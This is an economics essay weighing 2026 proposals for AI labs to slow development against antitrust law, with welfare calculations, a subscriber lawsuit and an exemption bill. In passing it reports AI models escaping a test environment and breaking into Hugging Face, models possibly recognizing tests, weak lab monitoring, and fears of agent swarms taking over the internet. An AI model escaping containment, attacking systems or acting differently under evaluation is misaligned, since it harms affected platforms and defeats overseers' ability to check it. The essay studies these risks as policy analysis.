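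The response of outside firms could reverse the result. Suppose pact members account for 1.6 percentage points of the estimated 2 percent probability of catastrophe, and other firms for 0.4. A pact that cuts the members' part by a quarter removes 0.4 points. If the other firms hire the members' researchers, win their customers and double the danger they cause, u is 1 and the total risk is unchanged. If their part rises to 0.81 points instead of 0.8, the pact raises the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000 and fails the test by $800 billion, before counting any cost to customers. Nobody can predict rivals' behaviour that precisely, so the best available safeguard may be to watch where researchers, customers and computing power go once the pact begins, and to end the pact if they move to careless firms.

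### What METR could and could not measure

Anthropic's reports on its own models, and outside reviews of those reports, show how well researchers can currently measure such risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice, but acknowledges that they may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. A commentary on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's rating of misalignment risk had risen from "very low" to "low", and that its best tests of whether models could automate AI research had stopped being informative because the models scored too well.

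In October, METR, an independent evaluator, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

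If today's models are safe mainly because their capabilities are limited, that reassurance will fade as they improve. Evidence about them is also a weak guide to the later models a pact would delay. The review is far too imprecise to detect a difference of 1 in 16,000, but it is more useful for judging individual clauses. A reviewer who finds that monitoring is weak has a reason to value a clause that strengthens it, even without estimating the probability of extinction.

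Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could redact or veto their review, though it did neither. METR later had much wider access for its study of automated AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Wider access did not settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it.

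### Who holds the evidence

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a sensible precaution if faster development is dangerous, but also what a company would do to protect its lead. Readers of the published assessment cannot tell which consideration mattered more.

Like the firms in the worked example, labs that want a profitable pact gain if others overestimate the danger, but a lab that wants to release a model gains if others underestimate it. The same lab may want a pact and a release within a year, so regulators should compare what it says on each occasion. Anthropic's low rating and Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent need not conflict, because the rating covers existing models and Hubinger was talking about the next decade. Regulators could require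 a lab asking for a pact to say in advance which test results would lead it to support ending the restriction, which would make it harder for the lab to adjust its estimate of the danger to suit its business.

Small errors in a company's favour are hard to catch from outside. In February 2026 Anthropic called the risk from automated research very low, relying partly on a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

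Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, describes a "massive information asymmetry" between companies and outside scientists. Outsiders would also suffer from a catastrophe, but they gain less than company staff from going faster, so they would probably weigh safety against speed differently. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can so other scientists can form their own views. Publication could also help with competition law, since labs could learn about each other's safety methods without meeting privately.

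If members claim a safety benefit but withhold the evidence for it, a regulator could examine that evidence in confidence or refuse to count the benefit. Refusing would discourage false claims, but it might also block a pact that would have prevented a disaster.

### When a mistake cannot be undone

Easterbrook (1984) argued in *The Limits of Antitrust* that when courts cannot tell whether a practice is useful or harmful, they should lean towards permitting it. He reasoned that if a court wrongly condemns a useful practice, other firms avoid it and the benefit may be lost for good. Firms accused of it later tend to deny using it instead of defending it, so judges rarely have a chance to reconsider. If a court wrongly permits a harmful practice, high prices attract new sellers and the loss shrinks, though Easterbrook accepted that this could take a long time.

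He did not extend this leniency to naked agreements between competitors. He wrote that the rule against them appeared beneficial, citing a government study that found enforcement had cut prices by 4 to 10 percent. Such agreements are so often harmful that condemning the occasional good one does less harm than allowing the rest.

*The Easterbrook Theorem* (2021) describes the idea that wrongful condemnation does more harm than wrongful permission as deeply embedded in antitrust. Baker (2015) argued in *Taking the Error Out of Error Cost Analysis* that those who use this idea to oppose enforcement overstate how common and serious wrongful condemnations are and understate the harm from wrongful permission.

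The prospect of a catastrophe could reverse both of Easterbrook's conclusions. He would ordinarily leave firms free to race because markets correct most mistakes, but new competitors cannot reverse an extinction. He would ordinarily condemn a naked agreement, but condemning a genuine safety pact could be the worst mistake. Suppose a regulator is 90 percent sure that the $500 billion pact is only a cartel, but sees a 10 percent chance that it would lower the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 1,000. Allowing the pact carries an expected loss of $450 billion. Forbidding it carries an expected loss of $750 billion, or 10 percent of the $7,500 billion that outsiders would gain from a genuine pact. The regulator should allow the pact unless it is more than about 94 percent sure that the pact is a cartel.

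A rule like that would allow most cartels. The regulator can do better by allowing the pace limit and forbidding the price floor. If the pace limit then turns out to be a mistake, it costs customers $200 billion instead of $500 billion, and outsiders still benefit from the chance that it prevents a catastrophe.

Permitting a pact by mistake may also do lasting harm. Competition brings high prices down only if new firms can enter, but a safety pact works better if they cannot join the race. A law that bound entrants could therefore protect a cartel from the new competition that would normally end it. A few labs that controlled the most capable AI might also gain enough political power to keep that control. Suppose a pact had a 1 in 500 chance of making such control permanent, and outsiders thought this half as bad as extinction. The expected loss would be $8,000 billion, which would cancel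 the whole safety benefit of the pace limit. An unrestricted race could also end with one company in control, so only the risk that the pact adds should count against it. Nobody can measure that added risk any better than the risk of extinction.

Delay also does irreversible harm. If the finished technology would save 6 million lives a year, delaying it by a year would lose those 6 million lives. To save as many lives on average, the delay would have to lower the probability of a catastrophe that killed 8 billion people by about 1 in 1,300, twelve times the 1 in 16,000 reduction that the $500 billion pact needed. The value placed on a life doesn't affect this threshold, because lives are at stake on both sides. The threshold would be lower if the calculation also counted the future generations that extinction would prevent.

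Bengio and colleagues describe the general problem as an "evidence dilemma," in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed. A pace limit that expires after six months unless outside evaluators support renewing it would make a mistake easier to correct. But the expiry date would not help a patient who died during those months, and the leading labs might keep any advantage they had gained.

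## The 2026 proposals to slow AI development under the test

AI companies' 2026 proposals to slow development emerged over about six months. In June, Anthropic published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Anthropic wrote that AI had not reached that point but was already speeding up AI research. According to Felstead, the company ended by calling for slower development and raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause.

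The employees' statement, "Pacing the Frontier", followed on 28 July, soon after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei, Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, signed it. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signatories wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, in case the world needed one, but did not yet ask any company to slow down. Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

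By 12 September Amodei wanted the slowdown itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed three steps:

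- Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Labs would go on training models under this plan, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Amodei thought an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk. He knew competition law was an obstacle to the second step. Fortune quotes him asking the government to mediate between the labs "or at least enable" their talks, with "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

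Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed in public the same day. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella did too. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier. Altman welcomed federal safety rules but said the labs did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to start work.

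President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". David Sacks, his former AI czar, had already accused Amodei of regulatory capture. On 15 September Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

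Two weeks later Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls. On 30 November Amodei outlined legislation that included speed limits, though he still considered a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In December Anthropic published Kaplan's post on how to measure capabilities, which would be necessary for any speed limit.

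### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's September essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they hope to represent all other paid subscribers in the country. They allege that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this makes each subscription worth less. They want three times their losses and an order against the agreement.

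*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on press coverage and executives' public statements, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They also quote Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, who confirmed that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. They present Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they might be breaking the law, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent.

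If courts accept that use of the request, companies will learn not to ask such questions in public. That would be a loss under the welfare test, because outsiders can judge a proposed pact more easily when its members discuss it openly.

The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if profit-seeking companies control safety through private agreements. In the test's notation, they claim that B is negative and leave open whether H is positive. They could win even against a pact that passes both versions of the test, because American courts may refuse to count H. They say they do not object to companies lobbying for regulation or an exemption, so their dispute with the labs is mainly about who should set the limit.

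The subscribers' weakest point may be the size of their loss, because a chief executive can praise a slowdown without slowing anything. If every lab carried on at full speed, the proposals neither harmed subscribers nor helped the public. The labs could also point out that Amodei described the coordination as a future step, some of which would need government support, and that his essay set no common speed or starting date. By early December there were apparently no reports of a ruling.

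### Four kinds of terms

The proposals of 2026 combine terms that would affect outsiders in quite different ways.

| Term | Harm it could reduce | Who could lose | Where rent could arise | Main unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Common limit on research speed** | Catastrophe, if safety research catches up | Customers who wait for better models; chip makers | Lower research costs and longer sales of old models | How to measure speed |
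| **Pause after a failed test** | Harm from the failed model and similar ones | Customers of every lab that stops | A lab that is behind gains time | How often the test is wrong |
| **Shared safety standards** | Accidents and misuse that controls would catch | Customers who pay for the controls; small labs | Fixed costs that keep entrants out | How well the controls work |
| **General waiver** | None by itself | Customers who could otherwise sue | Anything it lets the labs agree on, perhaps even prices | What the labs would agree on |

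### A common limit on research speed

A limit less strict than Gan's common rule could still reduce the danger. In Gan's model, a rule that let each lab put only 10 percent of its computing power into capability research would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 52 percent. By his formula for arrival dates, the takeoff period would last about 28 months instead of 18. A limit of 5 percent would lower the probability to 40 percent and extend the takeoff to about 33 months. If just one lab adopted the 10 percent limit, the probability would fall only to 68 percent.

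Customers would wait about 10 months longer for the finished technology under the 10 percent limit. But the share of computing power that serves them would rise from 45 to 85 percent, so using existing models should become cheaper if the labs still compete on price. A regulator could check whether they do, because high prices alongside idle chips would suggest that the labs had also begun to restrict sales, as the Indian cement makers did by leaving kilns idle.

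The labs might instead buy fewer chips, which would hurt suppliers, and B, E and H don't include suppliers. If Nvidia sells a chip for 30 that costs 10 to make, each cancelled order costs it 20 and saves a lab 30. The outsider version should count Nvidia's loss, although the loss is mostly a transfer to the labs. Because Nvidia has this money at stake, we can learn about as little about the danger from Huang's opposition as from a lab's support.

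The labs could profit from a slowdown without raising subscription prices. They would spend less on research and could sell each model for longer, and a leader might keep its lead. Karpf points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and promoting a potential market of $30 trillion while Amodei called for restraint. Karpf adds in a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. This is reasonable evidence of mixed motives, but it is less clear that a slowdown would raise the share price, because investors might pay more for a secure lead but less for slower growth.

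Under its first voluntary limit, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called this so inadequate that it left him nearly speechless. He supposed that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of full self-improvement and a critical level of capability. The waiting periods would then add up to at most 84 days, and less if researchers made good progress with older models in the meantime. A delay this short does customers very little harm and gives safety researchers hardly any time. Its main value may be as a trial of a rule that others could adopt.

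Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts his optimism more than he argues for it. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. Amodei fears that a pause would let authoritarian states build the technology first.

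They disagree mostly about f, the share of the danger that a pact removes, and u, the share of that benefit that outside firms undo. A purely American limit could achieve a great deal if a year of safety research is enough. If the research takes ten years, Chinese labs would overtake the American labs long before it was finished, and the American labs' customers would have waited for little benefit.

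Any limit also needs a measure of speed that labs cannot easily evade, because a lab that secretly broke the limit would improve its odds of winning the prize. Pachocki's measure, pretraining loss, is incomplete. A common share of computing power, as in Gan's model, would require inspectors to tell capability research from safety research.

Embedded evaluators could help catch cheats. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, but Karpf answers that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who can only write a report would be more like the South African cement producers' audit firm, which could not punish cheats.

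### A pause after a failed test

Pausing only when a model fails a test costs customers much less than delaying every model. Suppose that 2 percent of new models carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, and that three months of work by all the labs would remove the danger. If each life is valued at $1 million, the expected harm from each dangerous model is $800 billion. Suppose the three-month delay costs customers $60 billion, and that a test catches 80 percent of dangerous models but wrongly fails 5 percent of safe ones.

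| Average per new model, in billions of dollars | Cost to customers | Harm avoided | Net gain to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pause for every model** | 60 | 16 | −44 |
| **Pause only after a failed test** | 3.9 | 12.8 | 8.9 |

The triggered pause passes the outsider version even though three out of four pauses would be false alarms. It would fail if the test that triggers it caught fewer than about 20 percent of dangerous models. Nobody knows the real figure, but it could be low, since METR has doubts about whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

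A pause can also delay AI development by less than the length of the pause. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months even when research stops. If all the labs paused for a year at the start of the takeoff period, they would resume with four times as much. His equations imply that they would finish after about 23 months, only 5 months later than without a pause. Gan sets the probability of catastrophe after a 12-month pause at 40 percent, but that is an input he took from the AI Futures Project's judgement, and it assumes that computing power stops growing too. A pause agreement would therefore work better with a limit on how fast labs may go when they restart.

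Stopping research also leaves in place the danger from models already in use, which Gan counts separately from the danger of training a stronger one. The labs might have to withdraw the failed model as well, which would harm its users more than a pause alone.

The trigger also gives a lab that has fallen behind an incentive to fail. That lab gains time to catch up if its failed test stops everyone, and it loses relatively little. A leading lab would favour tests that its own models pass. An independent evaluator could choose the tests and let each lab resume once it had dealt with the danger in its own models, so a careful lab would not have to wait for the slowest.

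### The White House accord and shared standards

According to Gan, the accord asks each company for four layers of control: internal monitoring of what its models can do and how well they behave, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord has no penalties and leaves laws for later.

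Gan finds that the accord does not remove the incentive to race, because it sets no limit on speed. Turning the four layers into law would make them compulsory but would not change that incentive.

The accord could still pass the welfare test. Suppose it led every lab to raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 10 percent. In Gan's model, the labs respond by raising their research share from 50 to about 59 percent, yet the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 67.5 percent. That reduction would be worth far more than the controls are likely to cost, even though the race gets faster.

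Customers would be somewhat worse off, since the share of computing power available to serve them would fall from 45 to about 31 percent. The model probably overstates their loss, because its labs earn nothing from serving customers and real labs would be more reluctant to turn them away.

Outsiders will find it hard to learn whether the accord reduces any harm, because the companies need not publish their audit results. Gan's model does not measure how well the controls work either. Publishing the results would cost customers nothing, and the companies could leave out details that would help an attacker.

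The regular meetings may also raise antitrust concerns, according to a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that Gan cites. The obvious danger is that the companies would discuss prices, but they could also agree, even tacitly, to do no more than the standard requires. American car makers allegedly cooperated in that way to hold back pollution controls. Setting a minimum standard that each lab is free to exceed, and letting labs advertise that they exceed it, would avoid most of this problem.

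The accord does not bind smaller labs, so it does little to exclude them for now. If Congress required every developer to have an external auditor and a board committee, those fixed costs would burden entrants most, as the audit did in the earlier example of a large and a small firm.

### How far a waiver should reach

A waiver reduces no harm by itself, so the test applies to what it would allow. Amodei asked only for permission to hold certain safety conversations. That would help labs warn each other about dangerous behaviour. Lawfare notes that legal doubt can discourage such warnings. But a waiver for conversations would not obviously protect an agreement to limit the speed of development, the part of his plan most at risk under competition law.

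The companies have apparently approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The wider the exemption, the more it would resemble approving the whole $500 billion pact, including its price floor, instead of testing each clause.

In July, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill that shows what such an exemption might look like. One part of the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would let companies share information and help each other with serious AI security risks. Another part would cover a slowdown, because it would exempt agreements to reduce those risks by "delaying or otherwise limiting the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI.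 A common limit on the speed of development and a pause after a failed test could both qualify.

The bill covers risks such as help with biological or cyber weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control, and AI self-improvement that makes these likely. It also covers theft or copying of AI by China and certain other countries when this seriously threatens national security. It does not list ordinary fraud, so a pact like the one in the earlier fraud example would probably get no protection.

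Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before they began, describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, but they would not need its approval. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce the risk, with no more than an insubstantial part of the agreement serving any other aim.

That is a test of motive, and it can err in both directions. The exemption could protect the cartel with a conscience if its members persuaded a court that safety was their only aim, even though that cartel left total welfare lower than competition did. A pact that passed both versions of the welfare test could lose protection because its members also wanted to save money on research.

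The bill does more to check H than B. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall risk, for instance because customers moved to careless labs. The bill has no similar provision for an agreement that reduces the risk slightly at an enormous cost to customers. It also does not require the companies to choose the mildest restriction that would work, and it sets no end date for agreements. The notices would be exempt from public disclosure, so subscribers might not know which restrictions they were paying for.

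The bill's treatment of prices is also incomplete. Its exemption for sharing information explicitly excludes price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts, but its exemption for agreements to delay or limit AI does not repeat these exclusions. An outright agreement on subscription prices would still fall outside the exemption, because it neither delays nor limits AI. But a limit on the "use" or "deployment" of existing models could raise their price, just as the limit of 70 units did in the worked example, and the labs would keep the scarcity rent.

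A few changes would bring the bill closer to the outsider version. Congress could leave out limits on models already on sale unless those models had failed a safety test, extend the ban on price-fixing to every exempt agreement, and make each restriction expire unless an outside evaluator supported renewing it. It could also publish the notices with sensitive details removed.

Congress had not enacted any exemption when the subscribers sued. Even if this bill had been law, it would have protected a slowdown agreement only if the companies had notified the Justice Department first.

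### The charge of moat-digging

The Trump administration called the exemption request "moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted to protect their business from competitors. The core economic argument in Ferguson's version of the charge is sound. Suppose that entrants to the market in the worked example can make any number of units for c + 15 each.

| | Price above c | Consumer surplus | Members' rent |
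|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither regulation nor exemption** | 0 | 5,000 | 0 |
| **Regulation that keeps entrants out** | 0 | 5,000 | 0 |
| **Exemption for agreements on output** | 15 | 3,612.5 | 1,275 |
| **Both** | 50 | 1,250 | 2,500 |

Keeping entrants out earns the members nothing if they still compete with each other. An antitrust exemption alone lets them raise the price only until new firms find it worthwhile to enter. With both, they can charge the full cartel price, so Ferguson is right that asking for both deserves more suspicion than asking for either alone.

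But a real safety pact may need the same combination, because a careless newcomer can undo much of what its members achieve. In the table, the labs earn rent because the exemption covers output. If it covered only dangerous research, and the labs kept competing to sell existing models, keeping entrants out would not let them charge the cartel price. Suspicion should therefore depend on how much the exemption allows.

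*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, Washington Monthly, 2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse" and argued for structuring the safety talks another way until Washington has "real leadership". Altman's statement that the labs need not wait for an exemption gives this argument some support. If useful safety work can go ahead under existing law, the exemption is not indispensable to it. That reasoning works for joint testing and warnings, which courts would probably allow without an exemption, but not for a binding limit on speed.

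The labs reply that the rules they want would restrict them too. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had long argued for regulation even when critics accused it of regulatory capture, and his company had committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. In his November essay, he added that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Letting in evaluators is better evidence of sincerity than the essays, because an insincere lab would have more to hide from evaluators. It is still a fairly small sacrifice compared with giving up the income that a slowdown might bring.

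Amodei's turn towards legislation answers the objection from Karpf and the subscribers that companies should not set the limit among themselves, and labs do not need an exemption to obey a law. It does less to reassure Ferguson, because a law, unlike a private pact, can bind new entrants. Exempting small developers, as Anthropic has proposed, meets part of his concern. The labs could meet more of it by dropping the request for a broad exemption and supporting a limit set by a public body, with any scarcity rent going to the public.
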